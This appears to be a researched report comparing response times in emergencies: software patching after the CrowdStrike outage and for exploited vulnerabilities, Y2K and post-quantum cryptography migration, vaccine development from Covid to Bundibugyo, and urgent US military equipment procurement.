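CrowdStrike's security software receives frequent automatic updates over the internet. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company sent out a faulty update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July that made Windows computers crash. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that more than eight million machines had crashed by then.

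CrowdStrike had written and released the fix in little more than an hour, and it could already send updates directly to every customer's machine. But a computer that crashes whenever it starts may not stay online long enough to receive the fix. CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) gave customers a manual workaround for such machines. Somebody had to start each one in a repair mode and delete the faulty file, often in person.

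Many machines were working again within hours. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99% of the company's Windows installations were back online by the evening of 29 July, nearly eleven days after it withdrew the faulty update. That percentage includes machines that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines restored by then was probably lower. Still, ten days or so is close to the best that can be expected when millions of machines need hands-on work, since everyone could see which machines were broken and nobody needed persuading to fix them. An attack that knocked computers offline might force defenders who had counted on automatic updates to do the same manual work.

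The outage also shows why organisations test patches before installing them, since a system that can protect millions of machines within an hour can also break them that quickly. CrowdStrike then promised to release such updates in stages and let customers decide when to install them. These changes make another outage less likely but also delay urgent fixes.

### How quickly organisations patch now

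CISA keeps a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs), which are flaws that attackers are known to have used. By February 2026 it had about 1,500 entries and had been growing by around twenty a month. KEVs are established dangers with known remedies, so they should get patched sooner than most flaws. They do, but patching them still takes a long time.

The 2026 edition of Verizon's annual report on data breaches covers more than 13,000 organisations. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*, the median time to fully patch a known exploited vulnerability (KEV) was 43 days in 2025, up from 32 the year before. Organisations fully patched only 26% of KEVs, down from 38%. The median organisation had 16 KEVs to patch, up from 11.

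The credit-rating agency Moody's found a longer time, a median of 87 days for KEVs, in a study published in October 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). The study used data from February, and Moody's had already given the same figure in April, so it describes repair times before most of 2026's advances in AI. Qualys, a security company that supplied some of Verizon's data, found a median of only 9 days from detection to repair in its own records (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*).

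The three medians measure different things:

| Median | What each source times | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days (Qualys) | one flaw on one machine | detection | that machine has the fix |
| 43 days (Verizon) | one flaw across an organisation | detection | the organisation has fully patched it |
| 87 days (Moody's) | one flaw visible from the internet | first sighting by an outside scanner | the scanner no longer sees it |

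The gap between 9 and 43 days is mostly due to the last few machines to be patched. An organisation may patch most of its computers in a week or two, then take another month to patch an old server that staff are afraid to restart.

The reason for the difference between 43 and 87 days is less obvious, since two features of Moody's method should make its figure shorter. It covers machines that face the internet, which owners ought to fix first. It also leaves out the days or weeks that Bitsight, the scanning company that supplied the data, takes to learn to detect a new flaw. *Risks posed by unpatched software flaws vary by industry and region* (Moody's, 2026) plots the share of flaws still visible a given number of days after they were first seen. Flaws that nobody has repaired therefore stay in the count, and half of all the flaws are gone after 87 days.

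Verizon's median of 43 days seems to cover only the flaws that organisations did repair, since they fully repaired only 26% of KEVs. On that reading, out of every 100 KEVs, about 13 were fully repaired within 43 days and 87 were still open on at least one machine. A median over all 100 could not be calculated yet, because fewer than half had been fully repaired when Verizon stopped counting. Some of the other 74 had appeared late in the year and may have been patched since, but that is unlikely to account for most of them.

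The samples differ too. Moody's studied about 9,500 organisations that issue debt, many of them large, and Bitsight could detect only about 35% of KEVs. Verizon relies partly on data from companies such as Qualys, whose customers already pay to have their systems checked for flaws and may patch sooner than average.

Most machines can get a fix while few flaws are fully repaired, because one missed machine leaves a flaw open. In the Qualys data, 35% of KEV cases (one flaw on one machine) were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, and 9% stayed open for the long term. If each machine had a 9% chance of being missed, an organisation with 14 affected machines would fix all of them only about 27% of the time. Real misses cluster on neglected machines, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that 91% coverage is compatible with a full-repair rate near 26%. Tenable, another company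 that contributed data, reports lower coverage in *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). In nearly every product category, more than half of the affected machines lacked the fix.

Machines that never get patched may matter more for defence than the typical delay in patching. Moody's found no clear relationship between an industry's average patching speed and how many of its members suffered breaches, but breaches were more common in industries where more organisations had old, unpatched KEVs. In a typical month of 2025, close to 40% of the organisations had a KEV that had been visible for at least 45 days, and more than a quarter had one visible for over a year.

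Large networks were the worst affected. Among the tenth of organisations with the most internet-facing systems, 78% had a KEV at least 45 days old, compared with 7% of the tenth with the fewest. Telecommunications companies and universities did badly, while banks and utilities did better. But the scans cover only internet-facing systems, and the computers that control machinery in factories and power stations are often harder to patch. Engineers have to test each update at length and then wait for a planned shutdown to install it.

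Patching has slowed because the work has grown faster than the capacity to do it. The number of KEV cases in the Qualys data rose from 69 million to 527 million in four years, and in 2025 Qualys customers closed more cases than ever but still fell behind. Even the best organisations fix only 30–40% of cases in the first week after detection, according to Verizon's report, as quoted in IT Brew's *By the numbers*. Alex Pinto, the report's lead author, compared this rate to the speed of light and said that telling people to patch faster was no longer an argument.

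That probably holds for patching as most organisations do it now, with people assessing, testing and approving each change. The behaviour of the top 500 websites in 2014 is evidence against a more fundamental limit. Qualys also describes the rate as a ceiling, and it sells software to automate the work.

### How soon attackers strike

The security firm Flashpoint, whose figures Moody's cites, found that the first known attack on a new flaw came an average of 115 days after public disclosure in 2024, which would have given defenders time to spare. The average fell to 44 days in 2025.

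More recent figures are much lower. Another security company, Rapid7, tracked 43 serious flaws that attackers newly exploited in the third quarter of 2026. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* that the first attack came an average of three days after disclosure. Some of the drop from 44 days to three may be due to which flaws were counted, because a few that are first exploited years after disclosure can raise an average a great deal. Medians are less sensitive to such outliers. Rapid7's *Threat landscape report 2026* (2026) puts the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on CISA's list at 5.0 days in 2025, down from 8.5, while the mean was 28.5 days.

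On any of these measures, the first attacks now usually come before most organisations have finished patching. Attempts to exploit Heartbleed also began less than 24 hours after it was announced. Early attacks don't reach everyone, and many organisations that take 43 days to patch still avoid a breach, though fewer than before. In Verizon's data, the share of breaches that began with an exploited vulnerability rose from 20% to 31% in a year, and for the first time this was the most common way for a breach to begin.

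So far, AI is increasing the number of known flaws faster than the number of attacks. Microsoft broke its record for security updates in three consecutive months of 2026, and Poireault links the surge in discoveries to AI. Rapid7 found that AI played a working part in only 8% of the threat reports it followed, and its head of intelligence, Christiaan Beek, said the explosion in discovery had not yet led to one in exploitation. Flaws that defenders find first still need patches, so efforts to help defenders find them, such as Project Glasswing, also add to the number of patches waiting to be installed.

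### Changing software across a whole society

Heartbleed and Log4Shell each required one small change in many places. It takes longer to change a basic assumption that programmers have built into nearly all software. The largest completed example is the repair of the year 2000 problem, or Y2K. Early programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory, so many systems would read 2000 as 1900.

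The computer scientist Bob Bemer warned of the problem in print in 1971. Peter de Jager's article *Doomsday 2000* brought it to a wide professional audience in September 1993. In July 1996 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan urged President Clinton to act. The White House budget office set out a plan for federal agencies in February 1997, and on 4 February 1998 Clinton signed an executive order that made agency heads responsible for the repairs and created a council to coordinate them.

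| Clock starts at | Time until 1 January 2000 |
|---|---|
| Bemer's warning, 1971 | about 29 years |
| De Jager's article, September 1993 | 6 years and 4 months |
| Budget office's plan, February 1997 | 35 months |
| Executive order, February 1998 | 23 months |

The budget office wanted every mission-critical federal system ready by the end of March 1999. By then 92% were, and by mid-December 99.9% were. Some of the repair work had begun years earlier, so the record doesn't show that a government could start from nothing and finish in 23 months. The Social Security Administration began its repairs in 1989, and many banks had to deal with the problem early because their loans ran past 2000.

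Y2K was also easier to handle than a security threat in some ways, because everyone knew the exact deadline, the flaw could not adapt to the repairs, and teams could test their work by setting a computer's clock forward. The fixed date makes it hard to judge how fast the work could have been done, because organisations that had until 1999 had little reason to finish in 1998. Very little went wrong on the day, even in countries that had spent much less, and some critics concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. Others replied that those countries relied less on old computers and benefited from products that foreign companies had already repaired. Even if some of the work was unnecessary, the dates are a fair record of how long it took.

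A similar change is now under way in cryptography. Websites, banks and governments protect their communications with public-key encryption. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break most of it, though nobody is known to have built one. The remedy is post-quantum cryptography, which is based on mathematical problems that researchers believe would be hard even for a quantum computer.

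In this case, writing the fix was itself slow. The US standards agency, NIST, called for proposals in December 2016, chose its first four methods in July 2022 and published the first three finished standards in August 2024. Cryptographers spent most of those seven years and eight months trying to break the candidates. That work is difficult to hurry because confidence in a method comes from failed attacks on it.

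Installation will probably take longer still. In May 2022 the White House set 2035 as the target for moving federal systems. NIST's draft schedule of November 2024 would discourage the most common current methods after 2030 and forbid them after 2035. British guidance from March 2025 asks organisations to work out by 2028 what they need to replace, to move their most important systems by 2031 and to finish by 2035. Finishing in 2035 would be eleven years after the standards appeared and more than eighteen after NIST's call.

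Part of the change has gone much faster. By late 2025, about half of the web traffic from people to sites that use Cloudflare had post-quantum protection against eavesdropping. A few browser makers and network companies had switched it on by default, and most users noticed nothing. As with Heartbleed, coverage rose quickly where a few companies controlled many machines. Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or issued an update, are further behind, and so is equipment that is hard to update.

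The time to protect some secrets is already running out, because a spy can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once a quantum computer exists. In late 2026, US officials urged a faster switch after unpublished discoveries about the cryptography now in use, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

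In the same week, Anthropic published a new quantum attack, found by an AI model, on certain problems involving lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the new standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack does not break those standards. The group expected the attack to improve but advised organisations to keep switching to the new standards. If the attack ever improved enough to threaten them, organisations that had already switched would have to replace their encryption again, possibly while the slowest were still making their first switch.

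## How long does it take to get a new vaccine into people?

A software fix can be ready in days, and most of the delay comes afterwards, while users install it. A vaccine against a new disease takes much longer to reach first use, because developers have to test whether it is safe and works, which requires volunteers and, usually, an epidemic that is still spreading. Giving people a vaccine that already exists can be much quicker. New York's health commissioner called for mass vaccination against smallpox on 4 April 1947, and millions of people got a dose within weeks, although *The 1947 Smallpox Vaccination Campaign in New York City, Revisited* (Sepkowitz, 2004) questions how the city counted them.

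### Operation Warp Speed, 2020

Chinese authorities released the genetic sequence of the virus that causes Covid-19 on 11 January 2020. Two days later the American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of their vaccine. A volunteer received the first trial dose 63 days later, on 16 March, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. On 15 May the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a programme to speed up the development and manufacture of Covid vaccines. The first vaccine that American regulators authorised came from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech.

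| Date | Step | Days since the sequence | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Virus sequence public | 0 | – |
| 16 March | First trial dose | 65 | – |
| 15 May | Programme announced | 125 | 0 |
| 27 July | Large trials begin | 198 | 73 |
| 11 December | First US authorisation | 335 | 210 |
| 14 December | First US dose outside trials | 338 | 213 |
| 18 April 2021 | Half of US adults have had one dose | 463 | 338 |
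| 25 May 2021 | Half of US adults fully vaccinated | 500 | 375 |

The programme took seven months to go from announcement to first use of a vaccine. That figure makes vaccine development look faster than it was, because Moderna's vaccine had already been in human trials for two months when the programme was announced. First use came eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, and that is the better guide for a virus nobody has seen before. Even the eleven months leave out the decades of mRNA research behind the Moderna and Pfizer vaccines.

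New vaccines have traditionally taken more than ten years to develop. Developers test a candidate in animals, then in a few dozen people to look for obvious harm (phase 1), then in up to several hundred (phase 2), and then in thousands to see if it prevents disease (phase 3). They usually make it in bulk only after phase 3. *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines* stresses that the Covid vaccines went through the same steps. Developers saved time by shortening the gaps between steps.

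GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how companies overlapped the steps. Some ran animal studies alongside human trials, or relied on data from other vaccines built with the same technology. They combined trial phases or ran them concurrently, and started large-scale manufacturing before the trials ended. But no company began a large trial before it had safety and antibody results from a small group.

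Government money made the most difference in early manufacturing. A company would normally wait for the phase 3 results before making millions of doses, because it would have to throw them away if the vaccine failed. For some of the vaccines, the government paid for production during the trials, so taxpayers would have borne that loss. For Pfizer's vaccine, *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* explains, the government instead promised to buy 100 million doses for US$2 billion if the vaccine worked. Pfizer still carried the risk of failure, but it knew that a successful vaccine would have a buyer. By the end of 2020, the government had committed about $13 billion to the whole effort. It backed six vaccines, two of which had been authorised by the end of January 2021. As with the mine-resistant trucks, it accepted that some of the money would probably be wasted.

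### The waits that money could not remove

A phase 3 trial depends on volunteers catching the disease in everyday life. In Pfizer's trial, about 43,000 people received either the vaccine or a placebo. The main analysis counted 170 cases of Covid, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. The groups were about the same size, so the vaccine had prevented 1 − 8/162, or 95%, of the cases expected without it.

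The length of the wait is roughly

cases needed ÷ (unvaccinated volunteers × share who fall ill each month).

Suppose a trial needs 160 cases and has 20,000 people on placebo. The trial takes two months if 0.4% of them fall ill each month, and eight months if 0.1% do. A sponsor can shorten the wait by recruiting more volunteers, but it can't control how fast the virus spreads. The surge of infections in the United States in the autumn of 2020 brought the results forward. If other measures had suppressed the virus, the trials would have taken longer.

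The safety checks also had a minimum length. Pfizer's two doses were three weeks apart, and regulators then wanted about two months of monitoring for side effects. Together these took up nearly twelve of the twenty weeks between the start of the large trials and authorisation.

In March 2020, Nir Eyal, Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed vaccinating healthy volunteers and then deliberately infecting them, so that trials would not have to wait for participants to catch the virus. *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* recounts how the prospect of saving months, and thousands of lives, persuaded many people outside medicine. None of the vaccines authorised that year relied on such a trial. Deliberate infection would have shown sooner whether a vaccine protected young, healthy people, but developers would still have needed to monitor a much larger group for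 side effects.

Production also ran into limits, even with an early start. Representatives of one Covid vaccine factory told GAO that they waited four to twelve weeks for items that, before the pandemic, suppliers could usually ship within a week. Skilled staff were so scarce that Warp Speed asked for 16 Defense Department personnel to do quality control at two factories. Each batch also had to go into sterile vials and pass its tests, and the standard sterility test takes fourteen days. The programme aimed for 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. The first doses came early, but by 31 January manufacturers had released only 63.7 million. It took four months from the first dose to reach half of American adults.

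*Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022), by CEPI, an international body that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, estimates that combining the best practice from all the leading Covid vaccines would get a vaccine from sequence to authorisation in 250–300 days. The fastest actual vaccine took 326 days to be authorised in Britain, and the United States authorised it nine days later. The estimate assumes that developers already have experience with a related virus and that regulators still require phase 3 results.

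### Influenza in 1957, 1976 and 2009

Influenza vaccines ought to be quicker. Manufacturers have had licences to sell them since 1945 and still grow most of them in hens' eggs. For a new strain, they change the virus and keep the rest of the process, so regulators don't normally ask for a new trial to test whether the vaccine prevents disease. Three American efforts show how much time this saves.

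| Year | Clock starts | First doses | Mass supply | Epidemic peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Manufacturers receive the virus, May | August (about 3 months) | About 40 million doses by late autumn (about 6 months) | October |
| 1976 | President Ford signs the funding law, 15 April | 1 October (5½ months) | Over 40 million people vaccinated by 16 December (8 months) | None |
| 2009 | Government commits about $1 billion, 22 May | 5 October (4½ months) | Available to everyone by mid to late December (about 7 months) | Late October |

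The 1957 effort was the fastest, although unlike the later two it had no single decision behind it. Military virologists identified the new strain in May from a sample taken in Hong Kong, and manufacturers started work within weeks. Most of the vaccine still came too late, because the epidemic peaked in October. On 28 August, Surgeon General Leroy Burney told state health officers that "we will be criticized either for doing too much or for doing too little" (quoted in Dowdle, 2006, *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*).

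In January and February 1976, a swine influenza virus infected about 200 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey. Scientists thought it was descended from the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. The government's vaccine advisers met on 10 March. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* gives timing as one of their reasons for recommending mass vaccination. Manufacturers had until the next influenza season to make vaccine, whereas in earlier pandemics there had not been enough time to make it on a large scale.

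They nearly lost that advantage over an insurance problem. Insurers would not cover the manufacturers against claims for side effects, and Congress resolved this only in August, by making the government liable instead. Vaccination began on 1 October. The programme stopped on 16 December, after doctors noticed that some vaccinated people had developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare form of paralysis. The extra risk was about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated. The pandemic that the vaccine was meant to protect against never came.

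During the 2009 influenza pandemic, vaccines arrived later than planned. The United States declared an emergency over the new H1N1 virus on 26 April, and regulators approved vaccines against it in mid-September. Health officials had projected 45 million doses by mid-October and 20 million more every week after that, according to *Optimizing allocation for a delayed influenza vaccination campaign*. But the virus grew poorly in the eggs used to make the vaccine, and manufacturers had supplied only about 16 million doses by 23 October.

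The epidemic peaked almost exactly then, with visits to doctors for influenza-like illness highest in the week ending 24 October. The country eventually distributed about 125 million doses, according to *Effectiveness of Non-Adjuvanted Pandemic Influenza A Vaccines*, so roughly seven-eighths of the vaccine arrived after the peak. A vaccine takes about two weeks to produce much protection, so only people vaccinated in the first few days of the programme would have had that protection when the risk was greatest.

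Borse, Shrestha and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of Vaccine Program against Pandemic Influenza A(H1N1) Virus, United States, 2009–2010*, estimated what the programme achieved:

| | Prevented by vaccination | Occurred anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 700,000–1.5 million | 61 million |
| Hospital admissions | 4,000–10,000 | 274,000 |
| Deaths | 200–500 | 12,500 |

On these figures, the programme prevented between 1% and 4% of the harm. A single dose usually gave people aged ten or over an antibody response associated with protection, so the vaccine itself was not to blame. In simulations in *A Perspective on Multiple Waves of Influenza Pandemics*, a much larger supply in October would have made little difference, but the same supply two months earlier would have cut infections significantly. In one model, though, even starting five months earlier did not prevent a second wave. *Modeling vaccination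 campaigns and the Fall/Winter 2009 activity*, written before the first doses were ready, warned that vaccination starting in mid-October might not reduce cases much unless other measures delayed the peak.

Many of the late doses were never given. New York City distributed 2.8 million doses between October 2009 and early March 2010, but Marcello, Papadouka and colleagues (2014) estimate in *Distribution of Pandemic Influenza Vaccine and Reporting of Doses Administered* that doctors and clinics gave only 1.16 million of them. Demand probably fell as the epidemic subsided. Doses shipped therefore overstate vaccination coverage, just as factory output overstated the deployment of mine-resistant trucks.

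### Four days in Uganda, 2025

Sudan virus, a relative of the better-known Zaire ebolavirus, has no licensed vaccine. During a 2022 outbreak in Uganda, the World Health Organization (WHO) ranked three experimental vaccines for a trial. *Filovirus vaccines as a response paradigm for emerging infectious diseases* reports that the doses arrived about 80 days after Uganda declared the outbreak. The outbreak ended before a trial could start.

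The Ugandan researchers kept everything they had assembled. When the virus returned, the government declared an outbreak on 30 January 2025, and the trial enrolled its first participant on 3 February. *Implementing an intra outbreak ring vaccination clinical trial* (Muttamba, Bosa and colleagues, 2026) describes those four days. On the day of the declaration, the researchers called up staff who had trained in 2022. The next day they gave the staff refresher training and obtained ethical and regulatory clearance. On 1 February they set up cold storage, rehearsed the trial and began sending out field teams. The vaccine came from the national medical stores on 2 February.

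Each of these steps would normally take weeks or months. Clearance took a day because ethics boards and regulators had approved the trial protocol in 2022, and the researchers had kept it up to date. The doses had been in Uganda since the earlier outbreak, and the manufacturer used temperature logs to confirm that they were still good. Makerere University's Lung Institute paid the first costs while the sponsors processed the funds. Six teams, with up to 100 people in total, were ready to go into the field.

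The head start made this speed possible, so the four days are a poor guide to how fast anyone could respond to an unfamiliar virus. The count also starts at the declaration, whereas the first known patient fell ill on 20 or 21 January, about two weeks before the first vaccination, according to *Public health round-up*.

The four days also don't establish that the vaccine was useful. The researchers used ring vaccination, in which teams vaccinate each patient's contacts so that protected people surround the infection. *Five Hot Topics in Tropical Medicine* reports only 14 cases in the whole outbreak and 17 rings in the trial, whose full results were still unpublished when the paper was written. With so few infections, the trial could hardly have shown whether the vaccine worked.

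### The 100 Days Mission

The 100 Days Mission is an international attempt to make such speed normal. It aims to have a vaccine authorised for emergency use, and ready for production at scale, within 100 days of a pandemic threat. It also covers tests and treatments. The mission grew out of CEPI's vaccine target, which Britain took up in 2021 while chairing the G7.

Sources start the 100 days at different points. CEPI's 2022 report counts from the recognition of a pandemic pathogen, and its Covid comparisons count from the release of the virus's genetic sequence. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat tracks the Mission, and its *100 Days Mission clock* (2026) starts when the WHO declares an international emergency. For Covid that was 30 January 2020, 19 days after the sequence was released. The end point matters more, because on day 100 the vaccine is authorised and has a production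 plan but need not have reached anybody outside a trial. First use would come slightly later, and wide coverage months later.

Meeting the target would still be valuable. CEPI's *What will it take?* calculates that if it had been met for Covid, a vaccine would have been available in April 2020, after about 2 million cases worldwide instead of almost 70 million. But supplies would have been small at first, so the vaccine could not have prevented all of the other 68 million cases.

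CEPI's plan allows about five weeks to adapt a prototype vaccine to the new virus, eight to test it in a rapidly growing group of volunteers, and one to approve it. Eight weeks is too short for enough volunteers to be infected to show how well the vaccine protects people. Regulators would instead authorise it for those at highest risk because it produced a good immune response, and would measure protection during the rollout. Most of the reduction below 250 days therefore comes from accepting weaker evidence. Russia did something similar in August 2020, when it approved its Sputnik V vaccine 213 days after the release of the virus's sequence, before the large trial had begun.

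Under this plan, regulators would mainly give up proof that the vaccine works. That is much easier to accept if scientists know which antibody level protects people from a closely related virus than if they have never seen anything like the new one. The usual worry is safety, and CEPI says the plan should go ahead only with the right safeguards, but even phase 3 trials would miss the rarest side effects. In a trial that vaccinated 20,000 people, a risk like the one found in 1976 would be expected to produce about 0.2 cases.

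By January 2026 the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which tracks progress towards the target, had concluded that it was "not yet achievable in many areas". Its *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) cites falling research budgets and notes that only three vaccine candidates for the most worrying diseases had moved to a later trial phase in a year.

Four months later, on 15 May, the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, another relative of Ebola. The WHO declared an international emergency on 17 May. No vaccine against it had been approved. Uganda's stored doses were for Sudan virus, and candidates for Bundibugyo had undergone only limited laboratory and animal testing.

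The early steps went quickly. Once it had the materials, the Serum Institute of India, a large vaccine manufacturer, took two weeks to make trial doses of a vaccine designed at Oxford University (CEPI, *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response*, 2026). A volunteer had received the first dose by 24 July, day 68 (Xinhua, *First volunteer vaccinated in world's first Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine trial*, 2026). Moderna's candidate followed in early August. The first trial dose came 80 days after the first reported case, less than half the time it took in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16 (Lurie and Kelland, *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*, 2026).

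On day 100 (25 August), both vaccines were still in phase 1 and neither was close to authorisation. By then the outbreak had caused 5,515 confirmed cases and 2,642 deaths in the Congo (Cullinan, *Ebola At 100 Days*, 2026). On day 197 (30 November), when there were more than 12,100 cases, the Oxford vaccine entered a trial to test whether it prevents disease (CEPI, *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC*, 2026). Counting days the same way, the large Covid trials began on day 179.

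Governments and funders could have avoided some of the delay by making arrangements beforehand. Laboratories had the survivors' blood samples needed to measure immune responses, but agreeing to move them across borders took time. In August CEPI was still appealing for $128 million to keep its programme on schedule. Other causes, such as armed conflict in the affected area and attacks on health workers, would be harder to remove.

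Even a licensed vaccine from a stockpile took months to reach a trial. The vaccine, Ervebo, protects against Zaire ebolavirus, but scientists did not know whether it would also protect against Bundibugyo. On 31 July, a WHO expert group changed its position because of new data and recommended Ervebo for a large trial. The first doses reached the Congo on 21 August, and the trial opened in late October, more than five months after the emergency declaration, according to Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026). Uganda had needed four days to start its trial because its doses matched the virus and the trial was ready to run.

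Manufacturing has not delayed the Oxford vaccine. The Serum Institute had made about 620,000 doses by the end of November, before anyone knew whether they would protect people.

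## How long does it take to field urgently needed equipment?

Engineers can often test armoured trucks, bomb detectors or hospital ventilators in weeks, whereas a vaccine trial has to wait for volunteers to catch the disease. A suitable machine may even be on sale already. But somebody still has to choose it, find the money, sign a contract and get it made, and the paperwork can take longer than the manufacturing.

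### The ordinary pace

Without an emergency, the largest American weapon programmes take more than a decade on average to produce anything troops can use. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) measures the time from the start of a programme until some units have the weapon in its minimum useful form and can operate and maintain it. The 43 programmes that have reached that point took an average of 11 years, and 17 that have not are expected to take an average of 12.4 years. The expected average will probably rise, because it leaves out another six programmes that have no current date, mostly because of long delays.

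GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) attributes delays to the Pentagon's habit of committing to a design, a budget and a schedule before it knows whether the design can be built within the other two. The Army, for example, has made three attempts in eight years to develop an augmented-reality headset. The nearly 10,000 headsets of the first two versions don't meet soldiers' needs and will go into storage.

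The Pentagon also has a quicker route for new weapons, which is meant to deliver them two to five years after a programme starts, according to GAO's *Middle-Tier Defense Acquisitions* (2023). Results have been mixed. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes that GAO tracked entered this route with technology that was not ready, and some have ended without producing anything fit for use in the field.

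### Thirty urgent projects

Troops in Iraq and Afghanistan could request equipment through a faster process if lacking it put lives or the mission at serious risk. Their request went through commanders in the theatre and US Central Command to the Joint Staff in Washington, which "validated" it if they agreed that the need was real and urgent. Another office then assigned the request to a military service or agency, which chose an organisation to find a solution and usually paid for it.

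GAO's 2012 audit of these requests is especially useful because it selected them by cost and at random rather than picking famous successes. From the 70 requests that the Joint Staff had validated between April 2008 and December 2010, GAO took all 14 that were expected to cost more than $100 million and a random 14 of the other 56. It then dropped three, one because the Pentagon had ended it early and two because GAO could not reach anyone who knew the details. The remaining 25 requests had led to 45 projects, since some needs had several solutions. GAO had an actual or expected date of first use for 30 of these projects.

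The times run from validation of a request to when the first units in the theatre had the equipment, so they don't measure how widely it was fielded. They also exclude the weeks or months a request took to reach the Joint Staff. But validation came without funding, so the times start earlier than they would if measured from a funded decision.

| Months from validation to first use | Already fielded | Expected | All projects |
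|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 7–12 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| 13–18 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 19–24 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| More than 24 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 21 | 9 | 30 |

Of the 30 projects, 11 would have reached first use within a one-year defence window that opened at validation, and only three within a six-month window.

The 21 projects already in the field took a median of 13 months. This slightly understates the typical time, because slow projects were more likely to be unfinished when the auditors counted. The nine unfinished projects were expected to take a median of 19 months. The median for all 30 is between 13 and 18 months, but even that may be too low, since expected dates often slipped. Nineteen of the 30 projects ran behind their original estimates, 12 of them by at least three months. The other 15 projects in the sample had no usable date, in some cases because they were unfinished.

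Twenty-six of the 30 met or expected to meet the Pentagon's two-year limit, but officials told the auditors that a request had to look achievable within two years to be validated. The sample therefore covers problems that somebody already thought they could solve fairly quickly, so it is a poor guide to how long it would take to field a defence that nobody yet knew how to build.

For a similar reason, the gap between 13 months and 12 years does not measure how much urgency speeds up a project. The 12-year average includes submarines, missiles and satellites. The urgent projects were mostly smaller items such as bomb detectors, surveillance balloons and robots, and 17 of the 21 that had been fielded were existing products or modified versions of them.

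The fastest projects had large head starts. A tow truck for recovering damaged mine-resistant vehicles reached the field within six months, because one manufacturer had foreseen the demand and designed the truck before the military asked for it. Senior officials had also approved the purchase before the Joint Staff validated the need. A surveillance system reached the field in seven months, with help from an office that already knew the vendor and the product.

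The four slowest projects took, or were expected to take, 27 or 28 months. One was an intelligence data system that needed 21 months after the contract, partly because its managers had to explain it to the agency that ran the network and agree on rules for sharing data. Another was a one-year master's degree to train specialists in detecting homemade explosives. The Naval Postgraduate School received the task eight months after validation and expected its first group to finish 20 months later. More money might have started the course sooner, but the course would still have taken a year.

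### Why finished products were slow to arrive

In the audit, finished products took slightly longer to field than products that needed modification or new technology, even though nobody had to design anything. The table gives the median number of months from validation to each stage for the 21 projects that had reached the field.

| Stage | Off the shelf (8 projects) | Modified product (9) | New technology (4) |
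|---|---|---|---|
| An organisation has the task | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Money available | 6.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Contract signed | 9.5 | 4 | 2 |
| First use | 13.5 | 12 | 11 |

Off-the-shelf products took a median of four months from contract to first use, compared with eight for modified products and nine for new technology. But off-the-shelf projects took more than twice as long to reach a contract as to deliver the product afterwards.

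GAO traced the difference to work that was already under way. The 13 projects that modified a product or developed a technology all built on efforts that predated the assignment, but only three of the eight off-the-shelf projects did. One team was within weeks of delivering its first wide-area surveillance sensors to another military customer when the Joint Staff validated the joint request. A team that only knew suitable products were on the market still had to compare and test them, settle the requirements and find funding.

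Those steps could cause long delays. A project to buy sniper equipment for use at night and in bad weather waited 20 months for funding, while the Army, the Marine Corps and Special Operations Command each asked for changes. In another case, the Pentagon's agency for countering roadside bombs tested two detectors for buried explosives. Both failed at first, and the money arrived ten months after the task was assigned.

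The 11-month median for new technology is not a good reason to expect inventions within a year. It is based on four projects, three of which were responses to the same request for wide-area surveillance, and all four were already under way when the measured period began.

### What shortened the wait for a contract

Defence officials could legally sign a contract sooner by adding the order to an existing contract, letting a company start work before agreeing on the final price, or choosing one supplier without a competition. Projects that used any of these methods reached a contract several months earlier.

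| Method | Median months from validation to contract, with the method | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Existing contract | 5.5 | 11.5 |
| Price left open | 5 | 10 |
| No competition | 6 | 10.5 |

Many projects used more than one of these methods, and the audit did not separate their effects. The savings therefore overlap, and a project that used all three would not have saved 16 months. A buyer with an existing contract also usually knows the supplier and the product already, which would save time regardless of the paperwork. A government that skips competition or leaves the price open may also pay more.

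Access to money also affected how long projects took. The offices that normally buy weapons typically had funds within a month of getting a task. Laboratories and engineering centres, which depend on other organisations for funding, typically waited three months. Senior backing helped. Only two of the 11 projects with more than one high-level supporter reported trouble with funding, compared with five of the six with no such supporter.

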